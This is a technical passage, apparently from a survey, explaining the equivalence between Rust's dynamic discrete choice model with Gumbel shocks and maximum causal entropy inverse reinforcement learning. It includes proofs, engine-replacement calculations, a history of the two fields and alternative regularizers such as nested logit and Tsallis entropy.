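A softmax policy does not always mean a maximum-entropy model. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian IRL, which updates a prior over rewards using the demonstrations. Their likelihood is a softmax of the ordinary Q, from the Bellman equation with a maximum. Their agent therefore chooses randomly at the current step but values each action as if it would choose optimally at every later step. Rawat and Rust describe this as treating random choices as mistakes. The soft Q accounts for the randomness of the agent's later choices.

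The two models agree for a single decision, such as the lottery, but differ for the two-state engine with rewards of −2 and −1. Under Bayesian IRL, the owner replaces a heavily worn engine 48% of the time and a lightly worn one 25% of the time. Under the soft policy, the figures are 41% and 20%. Fitting the two models to the same log would therefore give different rewards.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Path weighting and causal entropy give each path a probability of 1/3. Under Bayesian IRL, the driver is equally likely to take either road at the first junction, so the separate path gets 1/2 and the overlapping paths get 1/4 each. These probabilities can change on the return trip, when the junctions come in a different order. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a defect because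 they think paths with equal rewards should be equally likely. But if the overlapping paths differ by a single block, most people would think of them as one route, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 looks more sensible than 1/3 each.

Ziebart and colleagues' other objections are harder to answer. The softmax of the ordinary Q makes the likelihood non-convex, so a search can stop at a local optimum, and nothing guarantees that the fitted policy earns as much reward as the expert did. However, Bayesian IRL gives a distribution over all the rewards that could explain the data, while the maximum-entropy methods give only one. Gleave and Toyer note this advantage but add that researchers had applied Bayesian IRL only to fairly simple problems, such as small discrete MDPs, while they had applied methods based on maximum causal entropy to simulated robots with continuous movements.

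## The equivalence: what it states, when it holds and where it stops

The econometric and machine-learning derivations end in the same soft Bellman equation but describe different agents. Rust's agent, here called the shock agent, sees a random payoff attached to each action and takes the action with the highest total value. The maximum causal entropy agent, here called the entropy agent, receives no random payoffs but earns a bonus for randomising.

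### The theorem

Give both agents the same MDP, with finitely many actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The shock agent maximises

E[ Σ_t β^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + ε_t(a_t) ) ]

where the shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale σ. The entropy agent maximises

E_π[ Σ_t β^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + σ H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

The theorem states that both agents have the same Q, V and policy π, so if they start in the same state, they produce any given sequence of states and actions with the same probability. Kang proves this for σ = 1, and dividing every reward by σ extends the proof to other values of σ. Mai and Jaillet (2020), in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, state the same result for problems without a last period, building on an earlier proof for problems with one.

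The reward is given here, whereas Ziebart and colleagues started from feature counts and obtained the reward weights θ as Lagrange multipliers. The two set-ups agree once θ is fixed, because the Lagrangian of the constrained problem, H_c(π) + θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E, is then the entropy agent's objective with reward θ·f, minus the constant θ·μ_E.

### Proof

Both problems break up into one choice per period. For the shock agent this follows from conditional independence, and for the entropy agent it follows because causal entropy is a sum over periods. With Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) in both cases, the two Bellman equations are

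shock agent: V(s) = E_ε[ max_a ( Q(s,a) + ε(a) ) ]

entropy agent: V(s) = max_q [ Σ_a q(a) Q(s,a) + σ H(q) ]

where q ranges over all probability distributions on the actions. The rules for Gumbel variables have already shown that the shock agent's right-hand side is the log-sum, σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/σ). Write W for this number and π for the softmax of Q, so that Q(s,a) = W + σ log π(a|s). Substituting this into the entropy agent's objective gives, for any q,

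Σ_a q(a) Q(s,a) + σ H(q) = W − σ Σ_a q(a) log( q(a)/π(a|s) )

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and π, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Because log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = π. The entropy agent's maximum is therefore also W, and only the softmax policy attains it.

Both agents' value functions thus solve the same soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one bounded solution, because each application of it multiplies the largest error by at most β. The two agents therefore have the same V, and so the same Q and π.

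As calculated earlier, when shocks are Gumbel, the entropy agent's bonus, σH(π), equals the average shock to the action the shock agent chooses. Rawat and Rust describe the entropy term as the expected value of the part of the reward that the agent sees and the analyst does not.

The equality holds only on average. When the shock agent takes an action, its shock varies with a standard deviation of about 1.28σ, while the entropy agent receives the same −σ log π(a|s) every time. The equality also requires the shock agent to choose optimally given its shocks. An agent that ignored them and chose at random with the same frequencies would have an average shock of zero. For any choice frequencies q, σH(q) is the largest average shock that an agent choosing with those frequencies can obtain.

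### The mean and scale of the shocks

Textbooks often use the Gumbel distribution exp(−exp(−x)), which has a mean of 0.577. If the shocks have mean m, the soft Bellman equation gains a constant. V rises by m/(1 − β) in every state, and every Q value rises by βm/(1 − β), because Q leaves out today's shock. The policy does not change, because all the Q values change by the same amount. At β = 0.9 and m = 0.577, V rises by 5.77 in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) uses this uncentred distribution but omits the constant from the recursion, which does not affect its policies.

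The constant drops out only because the agent receives it in every period whatever it does. If the agent can stop for good and receives no shocks afterwards, the mean assumed for the shocks changes its predicted behaviour. Suppose that continuing and stopping both give a reward of 0 now, with β = 0.9 and shocks of scale 1. The agent continues 83.5% of the time if the shocks have mean zero, but 99.5% of the time if their mean is 0.577, because every further period adds another 0.577 on average.

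Means that differ between actions are harmless if the analyst moves them into the reward, since a shock with mean m(a) is a mean-zero shock plus a reward of m(a). Mai and Jaillet's definition of equivalence allows for this by letting the two models' rewards differ by a fixed amount for each state and action. One use is in reinforcement learning, where algorithms often penalise a policy for straying from a reference policy π̄. With a penalty of σ times the divergence between π and π̄, the agent behaves like an entropy agent with an extra reward of σ log π̄(a|s), or like a shock agent whose shocks have that mean. (Mai and Jaillet print the shift as −σπ̄(a|s), apparently a slip.)

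The scale of the shocks matters more than their mean. If the entropy weight is half that scale, the entropy agent acts as if all rewards were twice as large. In the two-state engine example, an owner with shocks of scale 1 keeps a lightly worn engine (L) with probability 0.797 and a heavily worn one (H) with probability 0.591, while an entropy agent with a weight of 0.5 keeps them with probabilities 0.927 and 0.633. Behaviour depends only on r/σ, so an analyst can always restore the match by rescaling the reward. For this reason, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets the weight to 1 and measures rewards in those units.

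### The engine solved both ways

In the engine example, keeping pays 0 in L and −1 in H and leads to H, replacing pays −2 and leads to L, and β = 0.9. With σ = 1 the soft Bellman equations are

V(L) = log( e^{0.9V(H)} + e^{−2+0.9V(L)} )

V(H) = log( e^{−1+0.9V(H)} + e^{−2+0.9V(L)} )

Subtracting one from the other leaves a single equation for the gap d = V(L) − V(H):

d = log[ (1 + e^{0.9d−2}) / (e^{−1} + e^{0.9d−2}) ]

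Repeated substitution gives d = 0.701. The equation for V(H) then becomes V(H) = 0.9V(H) − 0.4744, so V(H) = −4.744 and V(L) = −4.043. In L, keeping is worth 0.9 × (−4.744) = −4.270 and replacing is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−4.043) = −5.639.

The shock agent follows a deterministic rule. Keeping a lightly worn engine is better than replacing it by 1.369, so the owner replaces it only when the shock to replacing exceeds the shock to keeping by more than 1.369. The difference between two Gumbel shocks of scale 1 exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + e^x), so the owner replaces the engine with probability 0.203 and keeps it with probability 0.797. In H, keeping costs 1, which reduces the gap to 0.369, and the owner keeps the engine with probability 0.591.

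The entropy agent has no shocks and chooses a probability directly. The table shows the value of several choices in L if the owner behaves optimally afterwards.

| Probability of keeping in L | Average Q | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.2700 | 0 | −4.2700 |
| 0.9 | −4.4069 | 0.3251 | −4.0818 |
| 0.7972 | −4.5476 | 0.5042 | −4.0434 |
| 0.5 | −4.9545 | 0.6931 | −4.2614 |

The total is highest at the probability that the shock agent's rule produces, where it equals V(L). The shock agent's chosen shock averages 0.227 when the agent keeps the engine and 1.596 when it replaces the engine. Weighted by the choice probabilities, 0.797 and 0.203, these average 0.504, which is the entropy in the table.

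Over the whole future, the observed rewards contribute about −10.1 to V(L) and the shocks, or the entropy, contribute about 6.1. The cheapest plan, which an owner without shocks would follow, is to keep the engine forever at a discounted cost of 9. An owner with shocks spends about 1.1 more in exchange for choosing when to replace the engine.

### Two vocabularies

The theorem lets a reader translate results between the fields almost word for word.

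| Object | Dynamic discrete choice | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| r | flow utility, period payoff | reward (or cost, with the sign reversed) |
| π | conditional choice probability | stochastic policy |
| Q | choice-specific value function | soft Q-function |
| V | integrated value function, log-sum | soft value function |
| Q − V | σ times the log choice probability | advantage |
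| σ | scale of the shocks | temperature, entropy weight |
| −σ log π | mean shock to the chosen action | entropy bonus |
| p | law of motion, beliefs | dynamics |
| f | explanatory variables | features |
| The data | panel of choices | demonstrations, expert trajectories |
| Estimating π alone | reduced-form model | imitation learning, behavioural cloning |
| Estimating r | structural estimation | inverse reinforcement learning |
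| Solving for V by repeated substitution | successive approximations | value iteration |
| Predicting behaviour after a change | counterfactual | transfer to a new environment |

Reinforcement learning and economics use "model-free" and "model-based" differently. Rawat and Rust point out that in reinforcement learning, a "model-free" method uses recorded transitions without estimating p. Economists often call a method that uses historical data "model-based", because an analyst could estimate p from those data.

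Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, use the equivalence to state both fields' task as a single problem. The aim is to find, from records of states, actions and next states, the reward with the smallest average squared error over the situations the agent visits.

### What a record of behaviour cannot settle

The probability of a sequence of states and actions depends only on the starting state, p and π, and the two agents share all three. Kang concludes that no data on (s, a, s′) can tell them apart. An experiment that changed the rewards or the transitions would not help either, because the theorem holds for every r and p. If the analyst gives both agents the same r and σ, the predicted response and change in V are the same for each. To separate them, the analyst would need evidence from outside the model, such as a workshop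 diary that shows whether replacements coincided with failed components. Even that evidence is problematic, because anything the analyst records becomes part of s, and the shocks then represent whatever remains unrecorded.

The theorem covers only shocks that are independent over time. If today's ε carries information about tomorrow's, the expected future value after action a is

E[ V(s′,ε′) | s, a, ε ]

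which depends on today's ε as well as on s and a. The total for an action is then no longer Q(s,a) + ε(a), and the derivation of the logit rule fails. Past choices also become informative, because they reveal something about shocks that are still in force. The entropy agent's policy depends only on s, so it cannot reproduce this pattern.

The error can be large. In an extreme case, two options have equal rewards, people care only about the present, and each person draws the shocks once and keeps them for life. Half of the people choose each option in every period, which matches the entropy agent's choice probabilities. But half of all people choose the first option ten times in a row, while the entropy agent does so in about one of every thousand ten-period runs. An analyst could improve the fit by adding the previous choice to the state, but would then wrongly infer that people find repetition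 very rewarding, when they just have stable tastes.

Rust's test of conditional independence, which added last month's decision to the model of replacements, is therefore also a test of the entropy model. Its rejection for the newer buses applies to both the logit and entropy models. Rawat and Rust attribute the conditional independence assumption to computational convenience. Likelihood methods that allow correlated shocks remain burdensome. Bayesian methods that simulate the unseen shocks alongside the parameters can relax both conditional independence and the assumption that shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. Other shock distributions lead to regularizers other than entropy.

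### Two likelihoods

The theorem is about behaviour, and two analysts who accept it can still estimate different rewards from the same log. For one log of T decisions, numbered from 0 to T − 1, econometricians usually maximise

ℓ_1(θ) = Σ_t log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

whereas the dual of the causal-entropy problem is

ℓ_β(θ) = Σ_t β^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves the duality for problems without a last period, using the discounted sum and a reward that is linear in features. At the optimum, the average discounted log-likelihood equals minus the causal entropy, though the theorem as printed omits the minus sign. Both are about −6.1 for an engine owner who starts in L. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025), which studies neural-network rewards, also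 uses the weights β^t.

The weights matter little when β is close to 1. At the β = 0.9999 that Rust used for his buses, the hundredth month still has a weight of 0.99. At β = 0, the discounted likelihood uses only the first decision of each log. At β = 0.9, if every decision is about equally informative, a very long log gives estimates only about as precise as 19 equally weighted decisions. The equal-weight likelihood uses the whole log and is the actual probability of the observed choices, whereas the discounted one, as Gleave and Toyer note, is not a normalised probability distribution. If the model is wrong, the two can also converge to different rewards, however much data there is, because they weight periods differently.

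The difference can be hard to see, depending on how the analyst built the dataset. Kang assumes that the records are independent draws from the expert's discounted occupancy. Early periods appear more often than late ones in such draws, so weighting the draws equally amounts to discounting later periods. Rust's panel contains every month of each bus's history, so equal weights on its records do not discount later periods.

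To see how the gradients differ, take σ = 1 and a linear reward θ·f. Write G_θ(s) for the discounted features that an agent following π_θ expects to collect from state s onwards, which is also the gradient of V_θ(s). Differentiating log π_θ = Q_θ − V_θ gives

∇ log π_θ(a|s) = f(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) G_θ(s′) − G_θ(s)

The data contain the state that actually followed, not the average over possible states. Let u_{t+1} be the difference between them:

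u_{t+1} = G_θ(s_{t+1}) − Σ_s′ p(s′|s_t,a_t) G_θ(s′)

Adding up the discounted version over the log, most of the G terms cancel:

∇ℓ_β = [ Σ_t β^t f(s_t,a_t) − G_θ(s_0) ] + β^T G_θ(s_T) − Σ_t β^{t+1} u_{t+1}

The bracket is the feature gap, the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. The term β^T G_θ(s_T) stands for the features that the agent would have collected after the log ended, and it vanishes if the problem itself ends there or the log is very long. With equal weights the cancellation is incomplete:

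∇ℓ_1 = [ Σ_t f(s_t,a_t) − G_θ(s_0) ] − (1 − β) Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} G_θ(s_t) + β G_θ(s_T) − β Σ_t u_{t+1}

The extra sum disappears only at β = 1. Sanghvi and colleagues show that Rust's nested fixed point algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL have the same gradient. They present the argument without discounting, so they don't need to address the weights, and they average over the expert's distribution, which removes the u terms.

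If the transitions follow p, each u_{t+1} averages zero, so the discounted gradient equals the feature gap in expectation. In a finite sample it usually does not. Suppose people choose between a sure payoff of 0 and the lottery that pays +2 or −2 with equal probability, with the payoff as the only feature and β = 1. One person takes the sure payoff, and another enters the lottery and wins. The lottery's average payoff is 0, so the model gives each choice a probability of 1/2 for every θ, and the gradient of the likelihood is zero. But the demonstrated payoff averages 1 per person against an expected 0, so the feature gap is 1 for every θ. An algorithm that follows the gap would raise θ forever after one lucky draw, because it leaves out the u terms, which also average 1.

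With many demonstrators, wins and losses even out and the problem fades. In a small sample, an analyst who knows p can avoid it by computing the gradient directly from ∇ log π_θ. This compares each observed action with the alternatives in the same state, so it does not depend on the lottery's outcome.

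## How two fields arrived at one model

Economists had the Gumbel version of the model by 1987, and computer scientists reached the causal-entropy version in 2010. Rawat and Rust write of "independent origins", and Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, write that the fields "developed in parallel". The computer scientist who introduced IRL cited Rust, so the citations don't support the stronger claim, often heard, that the two fields ignored each other.

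### From the logit formula to structural estimation

Both fields draw on dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman set out in a 1957 book. In 1960 Ronald Howard introduced policy iteration, a fast method for solving MDPs. Structural econometrics, which tries to infer preferences and beliefs from behaviour, is older. Rawat and Rust trace it to work in the 1940s at the Cowles Foundation, an economics research institute. Robert Lucas gave its best-known defence in 1976, when he argued that models of preferences predict the effects of a new government policy better than summaries of past behaviour do.

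Economists developed the dynamic model over about fifteen years. McFadden's logit formula of 1973 covered a single choice. In 1978 Thomas Sargent estimated firms' demand for labour over time, assuming that firms have rational expectations. Sharma and colleagues cite Robert Miller (1984) and Ariel Pakes (1986) alongside Rust as early structural work. Rust put McFadden's shocks inside Bellman's equation. He published his general theory in 1988 in the *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization*, which control theorists read more than economists do.

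In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid most of the computation. Under the logit rule, the difference between two Q values in a state is σ times the log of the ratio of their choice probabilities, so an analyst can estimate value differences from choice frequencies without solving the model. Other economists refined the method, and when Aguirregabiria and Mira's survey appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2010, the field had several competing estimators.

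Hotz and Miller's approach also anticipated a quantity that computer scientists later used for another purpose. When the reward is θ·f, Rawat and Rust's account of the estimator starts from

R(s,a) = f(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) R(s′,a′)

which gives the discounted features that the agent can expect to collect after taking action a in state s. The average of R over the starting states and the first actions is μ(π), the feature counts that Abbeel and Ng used in 2004. Economists compute R once so that they need not solve the model again for every θ. Abbeel and Ng used the average to check whether a learner's policy was as good as the expert's.

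### From control theory to causal entropy

Engineers had their own inverse problem by 1964, when Rudolf Kalman published "When is a linear control system optimal?" A linear controller corrects an error in proportion to its size, and Kalman wanted to know when such a rule minimises some quadratic cost.

A one-variable example shows that the answer isn't always yes. Let the error x become x + u after a correction u = −kx, and let each step cost qx² + u². Bellman's equation, solved with a value of the form Px², gives

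q = k²/(1 − k)

A controller that removes half the error at each step (k = 0.5) is therefore optimal if q = 0.5, which weights squared error half as heavily as squared effort. A controller with k = 1.2 overshoots a little at each step but still drives the error to zero. To be optimal, it would need q = −7.2, which rewards larger errors, so it is stable but not optimal for any reasonable cost function of this form.

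Kalman's inverse problem involves no randomness, and the engineer starts from the control rule rather than a record of behaviour, so Kalman didn't need a probability model. Later researchers started from recorded behaviour. Katja Mombaur and colleagues (2010) studied human walking and Bastien Berret and colleagues (2011) studied arm movements, and both groups re-solved the whole control problem for each trial cost function. Rawat and Rust compare this to Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, though they don't suggest that anyone borrowed it.

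IRL began separately. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits Russell with introducing it in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), while Rawat and Rust date the field from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to Arora and Doshi, Russell had in mind models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. Ng and Russell kept that motive and added a second, building agents that behave well in a particular domain. Abbeel and Ng pursued the second.

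At this stage computer scientists were working on the same problem as the economists but without their model, partly because they put the randomness in the environment rather than in the agent's preferences. In the grid worlds on which IRL researchers test their methods, a "wind" often blows the agent off its intended path. Wind randomises where a move lands, but the best move in each square is still fixed, so an optimal agent always chooses the same move in a given square. In 2024 O'Briant compared Rust's algorithm with a version of Abbeel and Ng's method in three simulated grid worlds. She concluded that the wind assumption causes a fundamental identification problem, which shocks to preferences can resolve. The IRL method was slightly less accurate than Rust's but up to 27 times faster.

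The softmax entered IRL with Bayesian IRL in 2007, and the soft Bellman equation was derived from Jaynes's principle in 2010. Reinforcement learning provided another reason to adopt the same equation. An algorithm that learns Q by trial and error is only sure to converge if it keeps trying every action in every state, and a policy that always takes the best-looking action stops doing so. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) built on Ziebart's work and added entropy to the reward to keep the learner's policy exploring, not to explain anyone's behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that the resulting equation is identical to the smoothed Bellman equation that Rust derived in 1988.

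### Herders in Ethiopia and the first proof

In *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences*, Ermon and colleagues (2015) studied a problem that an economist might have chosen, inferring the preferences of migratory herders in the drylands of East Africa from their movements. The herders face droughts and degraded land, and governments that set rules on access to resources seldom know what the herders prefer. Ermon and colleagues combined satellite and survey data and used a three-year dataset of movements in Ethiopia. They wanted a model that could simulate what herders would do if resources, access rules or the climate changed.

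Ermon and colleagues framed this as an IRL problem but took the model from econometrics, and proved that DDC models generalise maximum-entropy IRL. DDC models also cover the cases with chance and discounting in which the 2008 path model departs from the logit recursion. They also wrote a faster learning algorithm, and report that their approach predicts the herders' movements considerably better than the alternatives. They built the model to simulate a changed climate or new access rules, but the reported result covers only the conditions of those three years and does not test those simulations.

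Mai and Jaillet credit this work with the equivalence for finite-horizon problems and present their own proof for infinite-horizon problems as an extension of it. But Sharma and colleagues had already written out the discounted infinite-horizon recursion in 2017 and observed that it is "exactly" the one in Theorem 6.8 of Ziebart's doctoral thesis. (The two differ by Euler's constant, which does not affect the policy.) Sharma and colleagues did not prove a general theorem, because they wanted to use the link to bring Hotz and Miller's method into IRL. Mai and Jaillet's larger contribution was to place the logit model within wider families of shocks and regularizers.

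Several later papers treat the equivalence as established. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2022), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, present it as background. *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2023) cites Ermon and colleagues for the statement that DDC estimation is a maximum-entropy IRL problem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* cites Rust, Hotz and Miller, Ziebart, and Haarnoja for the same softmax model.

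In 2024, nine years after the connection first appeared in print, Anselmo Pitombeira-Neto and three colleagues derived it again in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Information Sciences*. They started from random utilities with Gumbel shocks and obtained the softmax policy of maximum causal entropy IRL. Rawat and Rust describe this as an independent derivation that rediscovered the DDC approach.

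### Who cited whom

Most of the references in Russell's *Learning agents for uncertain environments* are to work on computer science or animal behaviour, such as a paper on "Skinnerbots" and Richard Sutton's 1988 paper on temporal differences. But they also include Sargent's 1978 paper on labour demand and a 1994 manuscript by Rust, *Do People Behave According to Bellman's Principle of Optimality?*, listed as submitted to the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. At least one founder of IRL therefore knew that econometricians were estimating models of choice over time.

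IRL did not adopt the econometric model along with the citation. Ng and Russell's 2000 margin method had no shocks or likelihood. IRL first had a softmax policy with a consistent soft Bellman equation ten years later, and that policy was derived from Jaynes's maximum entropy principle rather than McFadden's logit model.

Authors who connected the two fields often didn't cite one another. The introduction to Sharma and colleagues' paper cites thirteen works from econometrics and robotics, but not the proof by Ermon and colleagues from two years earlier. Rawat and Rust's paper has more than a hundred references, including two of Stefano Ermon's later co-authored papers, but it omits the 2015 proof, Russell's 1998 paper, and the papers by Sharma and colleagues and by Mai and Jaillet. Rawat and Rust say that their review of IRL is selective, so they may have known about the papers they left out.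 Russell had cited Rust 28 years before Rawat and Rust compared Rust's model with IRL.

Researchers explain the separation between the two fields in two ways. Kang emphasises language, describing two literatures with almost the same probabilistic structure but "completely different vocabularies". Sharma and colleagues emphasise purpose, because roboticists wanted machines that reproduce expert behaviour and economists wanted to understand human decisions. Rawat and Rust also stress this difference in purpose.

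In the early years, different purposes kept the two fields apart more than different language did. The language was not so different, since Rust called his subject "Markov decision processes" in the title of his 1994 handbook chapter and had published his theory in a control journal. Russell, who was interested in how people and animals behave, found the econometricians' work. Abbeel and Ng wanted a learner that performs as well as the expert, which did not require a probability for each action, so they did not need the economists' main result. Ermon and colleagues, who had a policy question, turned to econometrics, which also fits this explanation.

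A difference in purpose does not explain the case of Ziebart and colleagues, however. They were predicting which roads taxi drivers take, which is a standard discrete choice problem, and transport researchers independently reached much the same recursion. The later authors also shared a purpose, since they were all working on the same connection, and differences in vocabulary better explain why they missed one another. Ermon and colleagues used "spatio-temporal preferences" in their title, Mai and Jaillet used "Markov decision process frameworks", and Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues used "random utility". A researcher who searched for any one of these phrases could easily have missed the other two papers.

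## Other shock distributions and other regularizers

Most shock distributions correspond to a regularizer that rewards randomizing, just as Gumbel shocks correspond to entropy. Convex analysis gives this correspondence without relying on algebra specific to the Gumbel distribution.

### The expected maximum and its regularizer

Fix a state and write Q(a) for the value of each action there. Whatever the shock distribution, the state is worth the expected maximum

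W(Q) = E_ε[ max_a ( Q(a) + ε(a) ) ]

For each draw of the shocks, the maximum is taken over affine functions of Q, so it is convex in Q. W averages this maximum over draws, so it is convex too. The derivative of W with respect to Q(a) is π(a), as in Rust's derivation of the choice probabilities. Economists call this result the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem.

To find the matching bonus, split the agent's decision into two steps. Any rule that assigns an action to each draw of the shocks takes action a with some frequency q(a). It earns Σ_a q(a)Q(a) plus the average shock to the action it chooses. The agent can therefore settle on the frequencies first, and then look for the rule that collects the largest average shock at those frequencies. Call that largest average Ω(q). Then

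W(Q) = max_q [ Σ_a q(a) Q(a) + Ω(q) ]

An agent who has no shocks but receives Ω(q) for choosing the probabilities q gets the same value and follows the same policy. Ω is concave, because an agent can always toss a coin between two rules, so it is a regularizer. For Gumbel shocks it is σH(q). An analyst who knows W can compute the regularizer from it:

Ω(q) = min_Q [ W(Q) − Σ_a q(a) Q(a) ]

Mathematicians call −Ω the convex conjugate of W.

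Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) proved this match in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* for the case where the shocks have a density that is positive everywhere and the choice probabilities vary smoothly. They studied games in which players respond to their opponents' past play under random shocks, and found the bonus easier to analyse than the shocks. The entropy case was already well known. The match carries over to repeated choice if conditional independence holds, because W then replaces the log-sum in the Bellman equation.

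A case without Gumbel shocks shows how this works. Suppose that there are two actions and that the difference between their shocks, ξ, is uniform between −1 and 1. Let the first action receive ξ/2 and the second −ξ/2. An agent who wants to take the first action with frequency q does best to take it when ξ is among its highest values, above 1 − 2q. The average shock to the chosen action is then

Ω(q) = q(1 − q)

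If the first action is better by d, choosing it with probability q = (1 + d)/2 maximises qd + q(1 − q). This probability rises linearly with d and reaches 1 at d = 1, because no shock is then large enough to offset the first action's advantage.

### Near-duplicates and nested logit

Independent shocks are implausible when two actions are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter can take a train or a red bus, which are equally good, and the bus company adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour. The logit rule then gives each option probability 1/3, so the train's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though it should stay near 1/2.

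The cause is a property of the logit rule that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio of two choice probabilities is exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/σ), which does not depend on any other option, so a new option takes the same fraction of each existing option's choices. In a dynamic model, these ratios depend on Q rather than on the reward alone. Q includes the value of later options, so an option that appears only in future states can change today's ratios.

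Daniel McFadden's generalized extreme value family keeps explicit formulas while allowing the shocks to be correlated. Feng, Li and Wang (2015) set out its definition in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*. With the overall scale set to 1, the expected maximum is

W(Q) = log M( e^{Q(1)}, …, e^{Q(n)} )

where M is a non-negative function that doubles when all its arguments double and goes to infinity when any one of them does. Its first derivatives must be non-negative, its second cross-derivatives zero or negative, its third zero or positive, and so on. These signs ensure that no combination of shocks has a negative probability. If M is the plain sum of its arguments, W is the log-sum and the model is logit.

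Nested logit is the member of the family that economists use for near-duplicates. The analyst sorts the actions into groups and gives each group l a dissimilarity λ_l between 0 and 1. With S_l = Σ_{b in l} exp(Q(b)/λ_l), the formulas are

W(Q) = log Σ_l S_l^{λ_l}

π(a) = [ S_k^{λ_k} / Σ_l S_l^{λ_l} ] × [ exp(Q(a)/λ_k) / S_k ], for an action a in group k

The first factor is the probability of choosing the group, and the second is the probability of choosing a within that group. For the commuter, the two buses form one group and the train forms the other. If all three options have value 0, the train's probability is 1/(1 + 2^λ).

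| Dissimilarity of the buses | Train | Each bus | Expected maximum W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logit) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 0.88 |
| 0 (full correlation) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

At a dissimilarity of 0.5, the shocks to the two buses have a correlation of 0.75. At a dissimilarity of 0, the shocks are identical, and the commuter treats the buses as one option.

In a dynamic model, the differences in the last column add up over time. With one bus, W is 0.69, and under logit the blue bus raises it by 0.41. If the commuter makes this choice every day and β = 0.9, the blue bus adds 4.1 to V under logit, 1.9 under nested logit and nothing under full correlation. A logit agent would therefore give up reward to reach a state with more copies of the same option, and an economist who used the model to value new services would overstate their benefit.

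The difference comes from the regularizer for nested logit, which is the entropy of the choice between groups plus, for each group l, λ_l times the group's probability times the entropy of the choice within it. At λ = 0.5, an agent with this regularizer receives the full bonus for randomising between train and bus but only half the bonus for randomising between buses, whereas an agent with the entropy regularizer receives the full bonus for both.

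A choice rule that treats duplicate actions sensibly cannot have the ratio form of the logit rule. Hofbauer and Sandholm consider every rule of the form π(a) = w(Q(a))/Σ_b w(Q(b)), where w is positive and increasing. In any model with a regularizer, the effect of Q(b) on π(a) equals the effect of Q(a) on π(b), since both are the same second derivative of W. For the ratio form, this symmetry requires w′/w to be constant, so w must be exponential. Logit is therefore the only rule of this form that shocks or a regularizer can produce.

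### Regularized Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning researchers usually start from the regularizer and leave out the shocks. In *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with

V(s) = max_q [ Σ_a q(a) Q(s,a) + Ω(q) ]

for any strongly concave Ω. (They write the regularizer as a convex cost, which reverses its sign.) They prove that each application of the equation still multiplies the largest error by at most β, and that the regularized problem has exactly one optimal policy. Their framework covers several algorithms that other researchers had derived separately, including soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, both of which use entropy.

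Adding a regularizer changes the problem, so the resulting policy usually earns less of the original reward. Geist and colleagues show that if Ω always lies between L and U, the policy earns at most (U − L)/(1 − β) less than the best possible. For entropy with n actions and σ = 1, this bound is log n/(1 − β). In the two-state engine example, the bound is 6.9, while the actual loss for an owner who starts with a lightly worn engine is about 1.1.

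Tsallis entropy is a common alternative:

Ω(q) = ½ (1 − Σ_a q(a)²)

With Tsallis entropy as the regularizer, the policy is π(a) = max(Q(a) − τ, 0), where τ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Machine-learning researchers call this rule sparsemax. Actions whose value is below τ get probability zero. With two actions, Tsallis entropy is q(1 − q), the regularizer for uniform shocks derived above.

Let d = V(L) − V(H) be the gap in value between a lightly worn engine and a heavily worn one. Keeping the engine is better than replacing it by 2 − 0.9d in L and by 1 − 0.9d in H. Under Tsallis entropy, solving the Bellman equation gives d = 0.853, so the advantage of keeping is 1.23 in L and 0.23 in H. The owner never replaces a lightly worn engine and replaces a heavily worn one 38% of the time, compared with 20% and 41% under Gumbel shocks. The sparse policy loses only about 0.26 of the original reward.

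This is useful for an algorithm that has to act well, since it never takes clearly bad actions, but it is a drawback for an analyst who wants to infer rewards. If the log contains even one owner who replaced a lightly worn engine, the zero-probability problem returns, and the analyst has to reject every reward under which keeping beats replacing in L by 1 or more.

Geist and colleagues also study algorithms that aim for the optimal policy of the original, unregularised problem. These algorithms penalise the distance between each new policy and the previous one. The penalty disappears once the policy stops changing, so it can stabilise learning without making the final policy random.

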